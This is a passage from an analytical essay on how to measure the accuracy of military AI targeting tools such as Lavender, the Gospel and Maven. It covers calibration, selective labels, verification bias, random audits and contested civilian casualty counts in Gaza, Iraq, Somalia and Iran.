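| 500 | 7.4 to 12.6 percent | 2,700 to 4,700 |

The last column assumes that the sample came from the same list of 37,000, compiled by the same rules, and that the checkers' verdicts were correct. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from either.

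#### Precision without calibration

The officers reported one percentage for the whole sample and did not say how it varied with the rating. A sample of 300 people might include 200 with ratings around 95 and 100 with ratings around 80. If 192 of the first group and 78 of the second were militants, the ratings would be close to calibrated, and the total would be 270 out of 300, or 90 percent. If 180 of the first group and 90 of the second were militants, the total would still be 270, but 90 percent of each group would be militants, so a rating of 95 would give an officer no more reason for confidence than a rating of 80.

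The rating may not have been meant as a probability. +972 Magazine describes it as expressing how likely a person is to be a militant, and The Washington Post calls it a percentage score. According to Fortune's summary, it depended on how many characteristics a person matched. Such a count can rank people well, but a rating of 80 need not mean an 80 percent chance that the person is a militant. To know whether it does, someone would have to check what share of the people with that rating were militants.

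The sample may have been large enough for a rough check of accuracy within score bands. Distinguishing 90 percent accuracy from 80 percent requires 86 verified cases per band, so 300 cases would have covered three bands. The result would have been useful because, according to the officers, the threshold changed.

#### Lowering the bar

B. said, "In a day without targets, we attacked at a lower threshold." Wolf uses an invented case to illustrate the general trade-off in setting a threshold. Attacking only people who show every suspicious feature might make 99 percent of nominations correct but miss half the real targets. Including people who show most of the features would find more real targets but also misidentify more civilians as targets.

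For Lavender, the effect could have been large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first threshold produced 20,000 names, of which 90 percent were correct, and that a lower one added 17,000, of which 70 percent were correct. The full list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 wrong names, an error rate of 19 percent. But if the army lowers the threshold on a day when it has run out of highly rated people to attack, all its targets that day come from the added group, where the error rate is 30 percent. The average for the whole list therefore understates the risk in that day's strikes.

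With calibrated ratings, a commander could have estimated this in advance. The 90 percent figure alone gives no way of doing so.

#### Who counted as a militant

The result of such a check also depends on the definition the checkers use. According to +972 Magazine, the sample was checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which was also the governing authority in Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. B. used a narrower standard, describing the remaining 10 percent as people outside the Hamas military wing. The law is narrower still in one respect, because it excludes someone who left the group years ago. The IDF's own reply to the Guardian bases lawful targeting on membership of an organised armed group or direct participation in hostilities, and such a person meets neither condition.

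If 30 of the 270 people whom the checkers confirmed were police officers or civil defence workers, then only 240 of the 300, or 80 percent, belonged to the armed wing. Careful checkers could still have reported 90 percent. B. said that the army at times defined an operative more broadly, and that the program then brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Whether those people counted as errors depended on the army's definition, not on the software.

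A similar problem affected the training data. A source who worked with the data science team said that the team had labelled civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as Hamas operatives. A program trained on such labels will flag civilians with similar patterns of communication. If the checkers use the same loose definition, they will not find the mistake in the sample.

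The checkers could also have missed errors because they used the same evidence as the program. Suppose 60 of the 300 were wrong, but the checkers worked from the same phone records and recognised only half of those mistakes. They would have reported 30 errors, a rate of 10 percent, when the true rate was 20 percent.

#### From a name to a strike

Another kind of error arose when phones changed hands. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Wolf separates classification, which decides whether person X is a militant, from identification and location, which decide whether the person in a given house is X. Lavender's ratings concern classification. If the check covered only whether the named person was affiliated with Hamas, it could have recorded such a case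 as correct.

A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. The magazine's sources said that on several occasions the target was not inside when the bomb fell, because nobody had verified his location in real time. So even if the 90 percent accuracy figure were measured perfectly, it would not be the chance that a strike killed a militant.

But the officers also described checks that could have made the error rate lower among the people the army attacked than among those Lavender selected. The check that a target was male would have removed any women Lavender had flagged, and analysts presumably rejected some wrong names when they found a second source. Estimating the difference would require the number of names the reviewers rejected, which nobody has published.

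The army seems to have assumed that the accuracy it measured once would stay the same. RUSI's analysis found no indication of a process for correcting the models while they were in use. Its author argues in a later review for IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, that militaries must keep reassessing such models after deployment to confirm their accuracy and prevent drift. According to the officers, people in Gaza were constantly changing phones within weeks of the check.

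### The Gospel and the counting of civilians

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings, tunnels, rocket launchers and other objects as targets. The Washington Post describes it as an umbrella system that collects estimates from hundreds of predictive algorithms. One of them searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst reviews the recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank.

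The public figures for the Gospel measure its output, not how many of the targets were real. Aviv Kohavi, who had recently retired as IDF chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023, the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. That is about 440 a day since 7 October, well above Kohavi's rate, so either production had risen sharply or "helped" covers many targets that were already in the IDF's target bank.

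The closest thing to a quality standard is an IDF statement, quoted in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, that the goal is "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. An analyst's opinion is a sensible benchmark for software meant to save analysts time. But a complete match would also reproduce every mistake the analyst makes, and seeing the recommendation first may lead analysts to agree with it.

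Two people told the Post about an internal audit that found language-processing software less accurate than a human officer. Former military leaders said that Arabic programs had failed to interpret slang correctly, and one person gave the example of "batikh" (watermelon), which Hamas operatives used as a code word for a bomb. Such errors enter the Gospel as inputs. The reports that reached senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who knew about the audit would still not have known which recommendations to doubt.

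The IDF denies that the tools make its strikes less accurate, and told the Post that they had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Its longer public statement (IDF, 2024) also describes its data tools as a way to make military activity more precise. The claim may be true of some tasks, since an analyst with good search software can find a contradicting report that they would otherwise have missed. To support it, the army would have to publish error rates for comparable targets with and without the software.

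Software also estimated how many civilians were present. A soldier told the Post that his unit used a simple formula for a planned bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The formula divided the number of people currently in a district, estimated from phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision.

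The soldier objected that phones run out of power and that children don't have them. Both problems make the count too low. The formula also assigns a district's average to each building, which would be a weakness even if the count were perfect. In a district where 800 of 4,000 residents remain, occupancy is 20 percent and every building shows green, even if all 800 are sheltering in ten buildings. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the digital tools that Israel was using in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The soldier said that calling residents to ask who was at home would have been slower but more accurate.

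### Maven in Iran and the Minab school

American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data-fusion platform, in the 2026 war with Iran. The dispute over its role concerns a strike on 28 February that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

The strike relied on outdated agency data. An analyst had written a note, but it was in a system that wasn't connected to the one used for targeting. Press reports in March attributed the error to people rather than AI. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon inquiry had cited overreliance on Maven. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

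These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A finding that people relied too heavily on Maven is consistent with the March reports that people were at fault. It is different from a finding that one of Maven's models misclassified a school as a military building. The events described could have happened without any model giving a wrong score.

A calibration check can reveal when software assigns more confidence to a score than the evidence supports. A stale record is a different kind of error, because it may have been correct when an analyst entered it and become false when the building's use changed. The software still displays the record accurately, so an officer who compares the screen with the database will find that they agree. This can happen even if the image recognition programs on the same platform are perfectly calibrated.

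Old records can still be studied statistically if someone groups them by age. Suppose that 98 percent of entries are right when analysts make them, and that 3 percent of the sites change their use each year and never change back. After ten years, about 72 percent of the entries are still right (0.98 × 0.97¹⁰). If a database holds 900 fresh entries and 100 that are ten years old, about 95 percent of all the entries are right, but more than one in four of the old ones is wrong. An officer who sees no date beside an entry cannot tell whether it is old.

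The analyst's note in Minab's case apparently contained the warning, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. A better-calibrated model would not have helped with that. It might have helped if entries past a certain age lost their approval until somebody reconfirmed them, or if the two systems were connected so that a note about a site appeared wherever the site did.

That is also why Palantir's reply settles only part of the matter. Palantir can reasonably say that a software supplier does not normally decide when an intelligence agency updates its files. But a fusion platform is meant to bring scattered information together, so officers who work on one all day have some reason to assume that what they see is complete. Responsibility for the missing connection depends on who was supposed to link the systems and whether the screen indicated that a source was absent or old. If it didn't,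 the design partly caused the officers' overreliance.

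## Outcomes that are never observed

According to the Israeli officers, staff tested Lavender on a random sample of the people it had selected. Most of what an army learns about its targeting software comes from cases that nobody chose at random. Officers approve only some nominations, patrols reach only some bombed buildings, and the army finds out whether a recommendation was right only where somebody had a reason and a way to check. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when they know the outcomes of only some cases and earlier decisions determined which ones.

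The warehouse's contents could go unrecorded in several ways. Suppose the software scores the building 0.1 and never nominates it. Nobody sends a drone to check the score, so if the building does hold ammunition, it will probably remain a missed target. Missed targets matter for calibration too, because a staff that looks only at nominations cannot check the low scores.

When the software nominates a warehouse as an ammunition store and an officer rejects the nomination, the file usually closes there. The officer may have caught a mistake or rejected a real ammunition store, and without a follow-up no one can tell which. Counting only approved nominations also makes the software look better than it is, because a careful officer rejects many of its mistakes before anyone counts them.

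If the officer approves the strike, the bomb may bury the evidence of whether the target was an ammunition store. Secondary explosions reveal some of the real stores, but there is no equally obvious sign that a target was misidentified, so staff will learn about few of their mistakes.

### Biopsies and bail

Medical researchers met this problem long before anyone used machine learning for targeting. Patients with a suspicious scan usually have a biopsy, which shows whether there is a tumour, but patients with a clear scan usually don't. Judging the scan's accuracy from the biopsied patients alone will therefore give a wrong answer. This error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

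Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an invented screening programme for 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. The Begg and Greenes correction applies the cancer rates found among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. That gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so by this estimate the scan caught 67 of 117, or 57 percent.

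The corrected figure depends on very few people. If 2 of the 40 had had cancer, it would have been 77 percent, and if only 1 had, 87 percent. Missed military targets could be rarer still. Suppose a district has 50,000 buildings that the software never nominated, and 100 of them are in military use. A random check of 500 would find one such building on average, and none about 37 percent of the time. Staff who happened to find two would estimate 200 missed targets.

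De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that if the test result alone decides who gets the definitive test, the share of positive results that are right stays unbiased. In the same way, selective verification would not bias a calibration check if staff looked only at the score when choosing which nominations to verify, because the verified cases scored 0.9 would fairly represent all the cases scored 0.9. They may not be representative if other information influences the choice. In a war it nearly always does, if only because a building's location affects whether soldiers can search it.

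Researchers can easily overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

In bail hearings, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and four co-authors, 2017) named this difficulty and proposed a partial solution called contraction. The method starts with the most lenient judge, who releases the most defendants and so provides the most known outcomes. An algorithm picks the riskiest of these released defendants for detention until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compare how often the remaining defendants failed to return with how often the stricter judge's released defendants did.

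Contraction works because the algorithm is only ever stricter than the lenient judge. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting the same limit as a student advising a company that made very small loans. He could check whether the borrower repaid when the software refused a loan that a human had granted, but not when the software would have granted a loan that the human had refused, because that loan was never made. An army likewise cannot observe the outcome of a strike that software recommends but its officers would reject.

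*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), about software that predicts acute coronary syndrome from heart tracings, treats the medical and legal problems as closely related. It cites evidence that judging a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially distort its measured performance.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a case that closely resembles a strike. After a cardiac arrest, doctors who expect no recovery may withdraw life support, and nobody can then learn whether the patient would have woken up. The paper applies standard measures only to patients whose outcome is certain and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the others.

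A strike differs usefully from these cases because the fact to be checked exists whatever the commander decides. The warehouse held either shells or grain the day before the strike, and somebody could have gone to see. In the other cases, the patient's recovery and the detained defendant's return to court never take place, so no investigator could find them.

### What 150 verified nominations can support

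Suppose the software has given 1,000 nominations a score of 0.9. Staff have learned the truth about 150 of them, and 135 of those were right. That is 90 percent, which matches the score, but the truth about the other 850 is still unknown.

The economist Charles Manski developed a way of working out what such data imply with no assumption at all about the missing cases. If the other 850 nominations were all wrong, 135 of the 1,000 were right, or 13.5 percent. If they were all right, the figure is 985, or 98.5 percent. In general, with v for the share verified and p for the share of those that were right,

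v × p ≤ true accuracy ≤ v × p + (1 − v)

The gap between the two ends equals the unverified share, 1 − v. Here the gap is 85 percentage points, and no analysis of the same 150 cases can reduce it without adding an assumption.

If staff drew the 150 cases at random, the usual formula gives a success rate of 90 percent, plus or minus about 5 points. Both calculations use the same cases and successes, and differ only in how staff obtained the cases.

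Suppose instead that only 600 of the 1,000 nominations were right, so the true accuracy was 60 percent. Secondary explosions and captured papers confirm 135 of those 600, while only 15 of the 400 false nominations are ever discovered. Staff would again count 135 right out of 150 and calculate an accuracy of 90 percent.

A staff can take a position between these by stating an assumption about the unverified nominations. If it assumes that 70 to 95 percent of them were right, the overall figure lies between 73 and 94 percent. That range depends mostly on the assumption, but a sceptical colleague can see the assumption and dispute it.

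Researchers still have to choose between accepting a range and making an assumption that gives a single answer. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study trade-offs between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. If they assume nothing about which outcomes are missing, they get ranges like Manski's. To get a single answer, they have to assume that among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is known is unrelated to what it was. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives similar ranges for the average loss in the worst cases, which may worry a commander more than the average over all cases.

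### Weighting the verified cases

The most common correction gives more weight to the kinds of case that staff seldom verify. Suppose the 1,000 nominations divide like this:

| Place | Nominations | Verified | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 500 | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| City | 500 | 30 | 21 | 70% |

A nomination in open country had a 24 percent chance of being verified, so each verified one represents about 4.2 nominations. In the city the chance was 6 percent, so each represents about 16.7. Weighting the verified nominations by these numbers lowers the estimated accuracy from 90 percent to 82.5. The margin of error grows to about 8 points, because half of the estimate now depends on 30 buildings.

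*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) sets out two premises behind a more elaborate version that also adjusts for a change in the mix of cases. Among cases with the same recorded features, those with observed outcomes must be as good as randomly selected, and every kind of case must have had some chance of having its outcome observed. Researchers can use the data to partly check the second premise but not the first. On intensive-care records, the method tracked the true error more closely than methods that adjusted only for missing outcomes or only for the change in the mix of cases.

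Both premises are likely to fail in targeting. An officer may approve a nomination because of the tone of an intercepted call, or because they misjudged a similar building last month, and neither reason goes into the file. Secondary explosions are a worse problem for the method, because they make the chance of verifying a case depend on what the building held. If shells in the city explode visibly and grain doesn't, even 70 percent is too high, and weighting the city cases more heavily carries that error into the overall estimate. The second premise fails if friendly soldiers never enter some districts, as may happen, because there are then no verified cases from those districts to weight.

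De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when every relevant fact is recorded. They propose using cases where experts decide consistently to fill in some of the missing outcomes. That seems risky for targeting. Officers may reject every hospital the software nominates because hospitals are on the no-strike list, and their consistency would be no evidence about whether a given hospital is being used for military purposes.

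*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) allows for decisions based on unrecorded information. The result is again a range, whose width depends on how much the analyst assumes about the missing cases. For targeting, a range probably reflects what is known better than a single number would.

### Comparing strict and lenient officers

Another approach uses differences in how often officers approve nominations. Suppose the 1,000 nominations are for raids, so soldiers see inside every approved building. Two officers each receive 500 nominations at random. The strict officer approves 50, of which 48 are right, and the lenient one approves 100, of which 87 are right. Together, they produce the same 150 verified cases and 135 successes.

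If the lenient officer would have approved everything the strict one did, the 50 extra approvals contain 39 real targets. The software was therefore right about 78 percent of the nominations that only the lenient officer would approve, compared with 96 percent of those that both would approve. If it was right about no more than 78 percent of the nominations that neither would approve, its accuracy over the whole set is at most about 80 percent.

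That last step extends a trend from the first fifth of the nominations to the remaining four fifths. Without it, the comparison adds very little, because the lenient officer's cases alone put the accuracy between 17.4 and 97.4 percent, barely narrower than the original range. The closer an officer comes to approving every nomination, the more informative the data, provided someone then finds out what was in the buildings.

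The subtraction also requires officers to differ in strictness and not in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* describes an invented court where one judge finds 95 percent of negligent people liable and 5 percent of careful ones, while another finds 55 and 45 percent. The first judge finds more people liable, 59 percent against 51, but is better at telling the two groups apart. If these were officers approving targets, the subtraction would yield 24 extra real targets among 8 extra approvals per 100 nominations. That is impossible, so someone would notice the error. A smaller difference in skill would produce a wrong but believable figure.

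An army could easily meet the first premise by using a duty roster to assign nominations to officers at random. At present, officers often specialise by district or type of target and the hardest cases go to the commander, so the nominations one officer receives are not comparable with another's.

Randomising whether a decision-maker sees a recommendation can answer a narrower question with fewer assumptions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computed risk assessment in a randomly chosen subset of bail hearings. They can calculate the difference in the judge's error rate between hearings with and without the assessment, even though they cannot calculate either rate on its own.

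For example, suppose the two officers approving raids are equally strict, and the second approved more buildings only because a screen displayed the software's score. The second group had 39 more real targets found and 11 more false raids. The nominations were divided at random, so apart from luck both groups contain the same number of real targets, and 39 more found means 39 fewer missed. The second group therefore had 28 fewer mistakes in total, although nobody knows how many targets either officer missed. The score still made matters worse if raiding a family's home is more than about three and a half times as bad as missing an arms store.

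In Wisconsin, the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following it automatically would have led to worse ones. That kind of result can help an army decide whether to show officers a score, but officers can't use it to work out how often a recommendation scored 0.9 is right.

### Filling the gaps with predictions

A staff might also use a second program to guess, from satellite pictures taken after each strike, which of the 1,000 nominations were right. It would be easy, but wrong, to treat these guesses as observed outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested this approach on several real tasks, and in every one the resulting confidence interval missed the true value.

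The paper's own method keeps the guesses but uses the verified cases to correct them:

estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (truth − prediction) over verified cases

Say that the second program's predictions average 0.82 over all 1,000 nominations and 0.85 over the 150 verified ones. The truth for those 150 was 0.90, so the program guessed 0.05 too low, and the corrected estimate is 0.82 + 0.05 = 0.87. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth, a tuned version of the method cuts the margin of error from 4.8 points to 3.7, as much as staff would gain by verifying another 107 nominations. (The original score is no use as the prediction here, because it is 0.9 in every case.)

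In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) list what the basic method needs. The verified and unverified cases must come from the same population, with chance alone determining which are verified. The predicting program must have been trained on other data, and its inputs must be available for every case. A second program for judging strikes would probably have been trained on confirmed strikes, quite possibly the same ones used as verified cases, and cloud or smoke would leave it without images of some unverified strikes.

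The first requirement matters most. When Song and colleagues made the chance of observing an answer depend on the answer itself, every method they tried was biased, including analysis of the verified cases alone. Predictions can make estimates from a random sample more precise, but they can't replace the random sample.

### Random audits before a strike

All these corrections try to undo the effects of a selection that nobody designed. An army could instead design the selection by having a computer randomly pick a fixed share of incoming nominations, say 15 percent, before any officer reviews them. A separate team would investigate each one as fully as it could, with more drone time, fresh sources and, where possible, someone on the ground. The team would record its finding without seeing the score before the nomination went on for approval.

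The draw would include both nominations that officers would approve and ones they would reject. The team would investigate before any bombing, so the evidence would still exist. The team could still be wrong about a building, but it would not be investigating only the cases where answers were easy to get.

The random draw doesn't have to give every nomination the same chance of being checked. In the table above, splitting the 150 checks evenly between city and open country would have reduced the margin of error from about 8 points to under 6, and the staff would know the correct weights because they had set the chances themselves. *Hidden Tails* suggests spending a limited budget by ranking outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of budget. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies decision-makers who learn an outcome only if they accept the case. In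 the simplest version, the best policy is to accept freely at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. By analogy, an army would audit new software heavily and then cut back, though never to zero while the war keeps changing.

If a full investigation takes two analysts a day, the 86 cases needed to tell 90 percent from 80 percent would take about 1,400 hours, or a month's work for nine people. That would strain a targeting cell of 20. But the number of cases needed hardly depends on the length of the list, and on a list of 37,000 names it means investigating one in 430. Each district or class of target that has to be checked separately adds to the work.

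A stronger version of this objection is that a lottery assigns good analysts to routine cases when they should be working on the doubtful ones. The staff can address this by investigating the riskiest nominations every time and drawing lots only among the rest. The weights correct for the unequal chances of selection.

A warehouse that has been on the target list for a week can usually wait two more days for an audit, but a mobile launcher may be gone in an hour, which is too little time for a thorough one. For such targets, the staff could save the drone footage and intercepts available before the strike and have the audit team study them later. This is a poorer check than visiting the site before the strike, but much better than inspecting it afterward.

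If a commander thinks a rocket crew will fire tonight, holding back for the sake of a statistic could get people killed. I do not think any audit should require that, and a written rule could exempt imminent threats before the audit draws its random sample. Manski's arithmetic can then be used to work out how much uncertainty the exemption adds. If 200 of the 1,000 nominations are exempt, and the audit puts accuracy among the other 800 at 90 percent, overall accuracy lies between 72 and 92 percent before sampling error, depending on how many of the exempt nominations were correct. If a commander called every threat imminent, the range would become too wide to be useful, so someone should also count the exemptions.

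There is also an ethical argument for the audit. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, about 15 of the 150 audited nominations are false, and a good investigation would find most of them before a strike. But an army that has shown it can investigate 150 buildings properly may have to explain why it didn't investigate the other 850. It can truthfully answer that it lacks the people to investigate them all. The legal standard of feasible precautions can allow for that, though less easily if the list is long only because software made it so.

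Investigating archived and non-urgent nominations avoids much of this trouble. Nobody is waiting to strike a building that officers rejected in March or one whose nomination lapsed, so investigating it delays nothing and leaves no one exposed. It also provides outcomes for rejected nominations, which ordinary follow-up almost never covers. D'Amour notes that software, unlike a human decision-maker, can be run again on old cases, so a staff can run the current version on the data from March and compare its scores with what investigators have since found.

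For this to work, the archive has to include the original data as well as the verdict, and investigators need to establish what the building was used for in March rather than what it is used for now. If the army has since taken the district, they can search the building and question the neighbours. If the building was bombed before they could search it, they have to rely on evidence from the rubble.

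## Outcomes that are contested

People who investigate the same strike sometimes disagree about who it hit. The army may report that it hit fighters, while neighbours report that it hit a family. Anyone checking the software then has more than one label (a recorded answer that stands in for ground truth) for that strike and has to decide how far to trust each.

Most published disputes are about how many civilians died, but a calibration check requires data on whether the target was correctly identified. A bomb on a real ammunition store can kill the family next door, and there may be no deaths if the building was actually a grain warehouse. The two questions are more closely related when the target is a person, because the nomination was wrong if the man the army aimed at was a civilian.

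### How far apart the counts are

| Campaign | Civilian deaths the US or its coalition accepted | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, since 2007 | 5 | 91 to 167 |
| Mosul, October 2016 to July 2017 | 326 | at least 3,200, including deaths from Iraqi fire |
| Deir Ezzor, Syria | fewer than 30 | at least 695 |

The Somali figures come from *US Forces in Somalia* by Airwars, a British group that collects local reports of civilian deaths and grades the evidence for each incident. The range covers 37 incidents that the US has confirmed, or that at least two credible sources reported when American forces were probably active nearby. Its low end, 91, is 18 times the official figure. Adding the other 62 alleged incidents, including 14 that Airwars discounts, would raise the range to between 244 and 407 deaths.

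The Associated Press compared morgue lists with several databases and found that 9,000 to 11,000 people had died in the battle for Mosul against the Islamic State group (ISIS), according to VOA's *Cost of Victory in Mosul*. Coalition or Iraqi fire killed about a third and ISIS another third, and nobody could establish which side killed the rest. Iraq's prime minister put the civilian dead at 1,260. The morgue's list had 9,606 names, but according to Truthdig's *Vast Undercount of Mosul Dead*, the reporters had confirmed only about 4,200 as civilians, and some of the others were probably ISIS fighters.

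The figures for Deir Ezzor are from Airwars (2022). It calculated that the US had conceded 3 percent of the deaths in even the most conservative estimate there, compared with over a third of the deaths alleged in Mosul. The 326 deaths in the table are only a tenth of the Associated Press figure, but that figure includes deaths from Iraqi fire, and the coalition had nearly five more years to accept cases before Airwars made its comparison.

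Counts from the 2026 war in Iran also vary widely. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, gives a range of 1,030 to 2,362 civilian deaths over 40 days. It attributes the wide range to an internet blackout, restrictions on journalists and the condition of the bodies, about 40 percent of which could not be identified at first.

### A field study of 103 strikes

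Most investigations begin with an allegation, so they can't show what share of all strikes killed civilians. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tried to measure that share for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2017 by sampling strikes in northern Iraq, whether or not anyone had made an allegation about them. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), they describe going house by house through towns that Iraqi forces had retaken.

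They worked in a dense neighbourhood of East Mosul, the suburban town of Qayyarah and the small settlement of Shura. They used before-and-after satellite images to help find every damaged building, and excluded those that people had demolished in revenge against ISIS. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS use, and checked each reported civilian death with local officials.

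Investigators identified 103 air strikes and found that one in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths. Democracy Now!'s *Damning New Report Shows US Airstrikes* (2017) reports that the coalition's own data for Iraq showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157, while the rate found on the ground was 31 times as high.

With 103 strikes, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 28 percent. The true interval is wider because the strikes cluster in three places, but even 12 percent would be 19 times the official rate. Khan and Gopal think any bias probably made their figure too low, because they left out West Mosul, where the fighting was worse, and because the coalition had unusually good informants in the area they surveyed. But a house-to-house survey mostly finds strikes on houses, while the official total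 also includes strikes on vehicles and fighting positions, where civilians are less likely to be. Some strikes in the sample may also have been Iraqi, though Khan says the rate was similar among those they could identify as the coalition's.

The study also gives a rough measure of how often the targets themselves were wrong. In ASU Now's *ASU professors say military is off when reporting civilian deaths* (2017), Khan said that poor or outdated intelligence probably caused half of the incidents in which civilians died. That would be about one strike in ten. The precision of target selection would then be at most about 90 percent, because the count leaves out strikes on the wrong building when nobody was inside. These strikes took place before American forces had Project Maven, so they offer a rough baseline for targeting by human analysts.

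### How each source goes wrong

A drone camera can record exactly where a bomb lands without showing who was in the building. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the Mosul home of Basim Razzo and the house next door, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. It had planned the strike in advance, filmed the site with drones, and believed the house was an ISIS headquarters. Khan pointed out to officers that many women under ISIS rarely went outside, so days of footage of an ordinary family home might show only men. After the strike, the coalition posted its video online and described the strike as a successful attack on a car-bomb factory. It admitted the mistake only after Razzo and the two reporters had pressed it for months.

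Official reviews often rely on the same kind of evidence. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* cites a study of 228 American investigations from 2002 to 2015. Investigators visited the site in 16 percent of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent. The military's Africa Command said it had interviewed no witnesses in Somalia, partly because it could not reach places held by the armed group al-Shabab. It had a good reason not to visit those places, but its reviews were still limited by what the video could show.

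Reviews also depend on strike logs and on how precisely someone describes an incident. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, defended its reviews in his *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com* (2017), writing that Airwars' assertions were often "unsupported by fact". The coalition had judged 258 of 270 allegations from Airwars non-credible. In 119 cases it had no record of a strike nearby, and in 60 the date or place was too vague to check. It lacked enough evidence for the other 79 or was still assessing them.

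Airwars later compared its correspondence with the coalition's declassified files. Its article *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (Responsible Statecraft, 2022) reports that the coalition rejected 67 of 70 cases on which it had asked Airwars for details. The coalition closed at least 18 of them before Airwars's answer arrived. In one case, coalition assessors asked which of three Mosul neighbourhoods the deaths were in, and Airwars sent coordinates in Ma'moon. The assessors closed the case because there had been no strikes in Mushayrifa, one of the other two neighbourhoods.

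Both sides therefore describe an acceptance rate of about 4 percent but disagree about what it means. A calibration check should not count "non-credible" as evidence that the target was correct. If an allegation is too vague to investigate, the outcome is unknown, and the checker should record it as unknown.

Local accounts can also be biased or incomplete. Khan and Gopal visited some sites months after the bombing, when ISIS families had fled or were in camps, so the people they met tended to favour the government. Elsewhere, a witness may live under an armed group that wants every dead fighter called a civilian. Airwars gathers most of its reports from local media and social media, so it can easily miss a strike on a remote herders' camp. If the army misses the same deaths, both records will wrongly show no civilian deaths.

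Witnesses may also not know whose aircraft carried out a strike. Sterman (2024), in *An alleged Turkish strike in Somalia emphasizes the challenge of tracking strikes*, examined Airwars' count of American strikes, which rose from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023. Strikes declared by the US rose only from 13 to 15, while alleged US strikes rose from 7 to 32. In 13 of the disputed entries, Airwars noted that no source directly implicated the US. It inferred American involvement from Somali references to "international partners", who might have been Turkish.

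Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, replied that broad criteria help the group record incidents that might otherwise go unreported, which it then asks Africa Command to clarify. She added that states are responsible for declaring their own strikes. In August 2024 Airwars added a category for unknown international forces. Sterman's criticism affects the number of strikes more than the estimate of 91 to 167 deaths, which excludes contested and single-source incidents. But a list designed to include every possible case is more useful for finding leads than for supplying labels. The grading standards also vary between wars. In Gaza, where local sources rarely name the attacker, one source naming a belligerent is enough for Airwars to rate an incident "fair".

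### Counting the dead as fighters by default

In April 2018, Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur in Somalia had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. Local sources say two of the men were also civilians, but it is harder to get men reclassified as civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that all men of military age counted as legitimate targets if observers saw them with suspected al-Shabab members in places the US classed as supportive of the group.

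If staff carry that rule over into the record of who died, the recommendation becomes its own proof. Software nominates a man as a fighter, a strike kills him, and the file lists a dead fighter because nobody has shown otherwise. With p for the share of nominations that were truly correct and d for the chance that someone later exposes a mistake,

recorded precision = 1 − (1 − p) × d

Suppose investigators expose one mistaken nomination in ten, and the other nine stay on file as correct. The files will then show 96 percent of nominations as correct if 60 percent actually were, and 92 percent if only 20 percent were. The recorded figure mostly measures how rarely anyone overturns a label, and a program retrained on those files would treat most of its past mistakes as successes.

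The opposite default, counting everyone as a civilian until the army proves otherwise, would make good software look bad for the same reason. A checker can avoid both defaults by recording "fighter", "civilian" and "unknown" separately and calculating the range of results that the unknown cases allow.

### Imperfect reference standards

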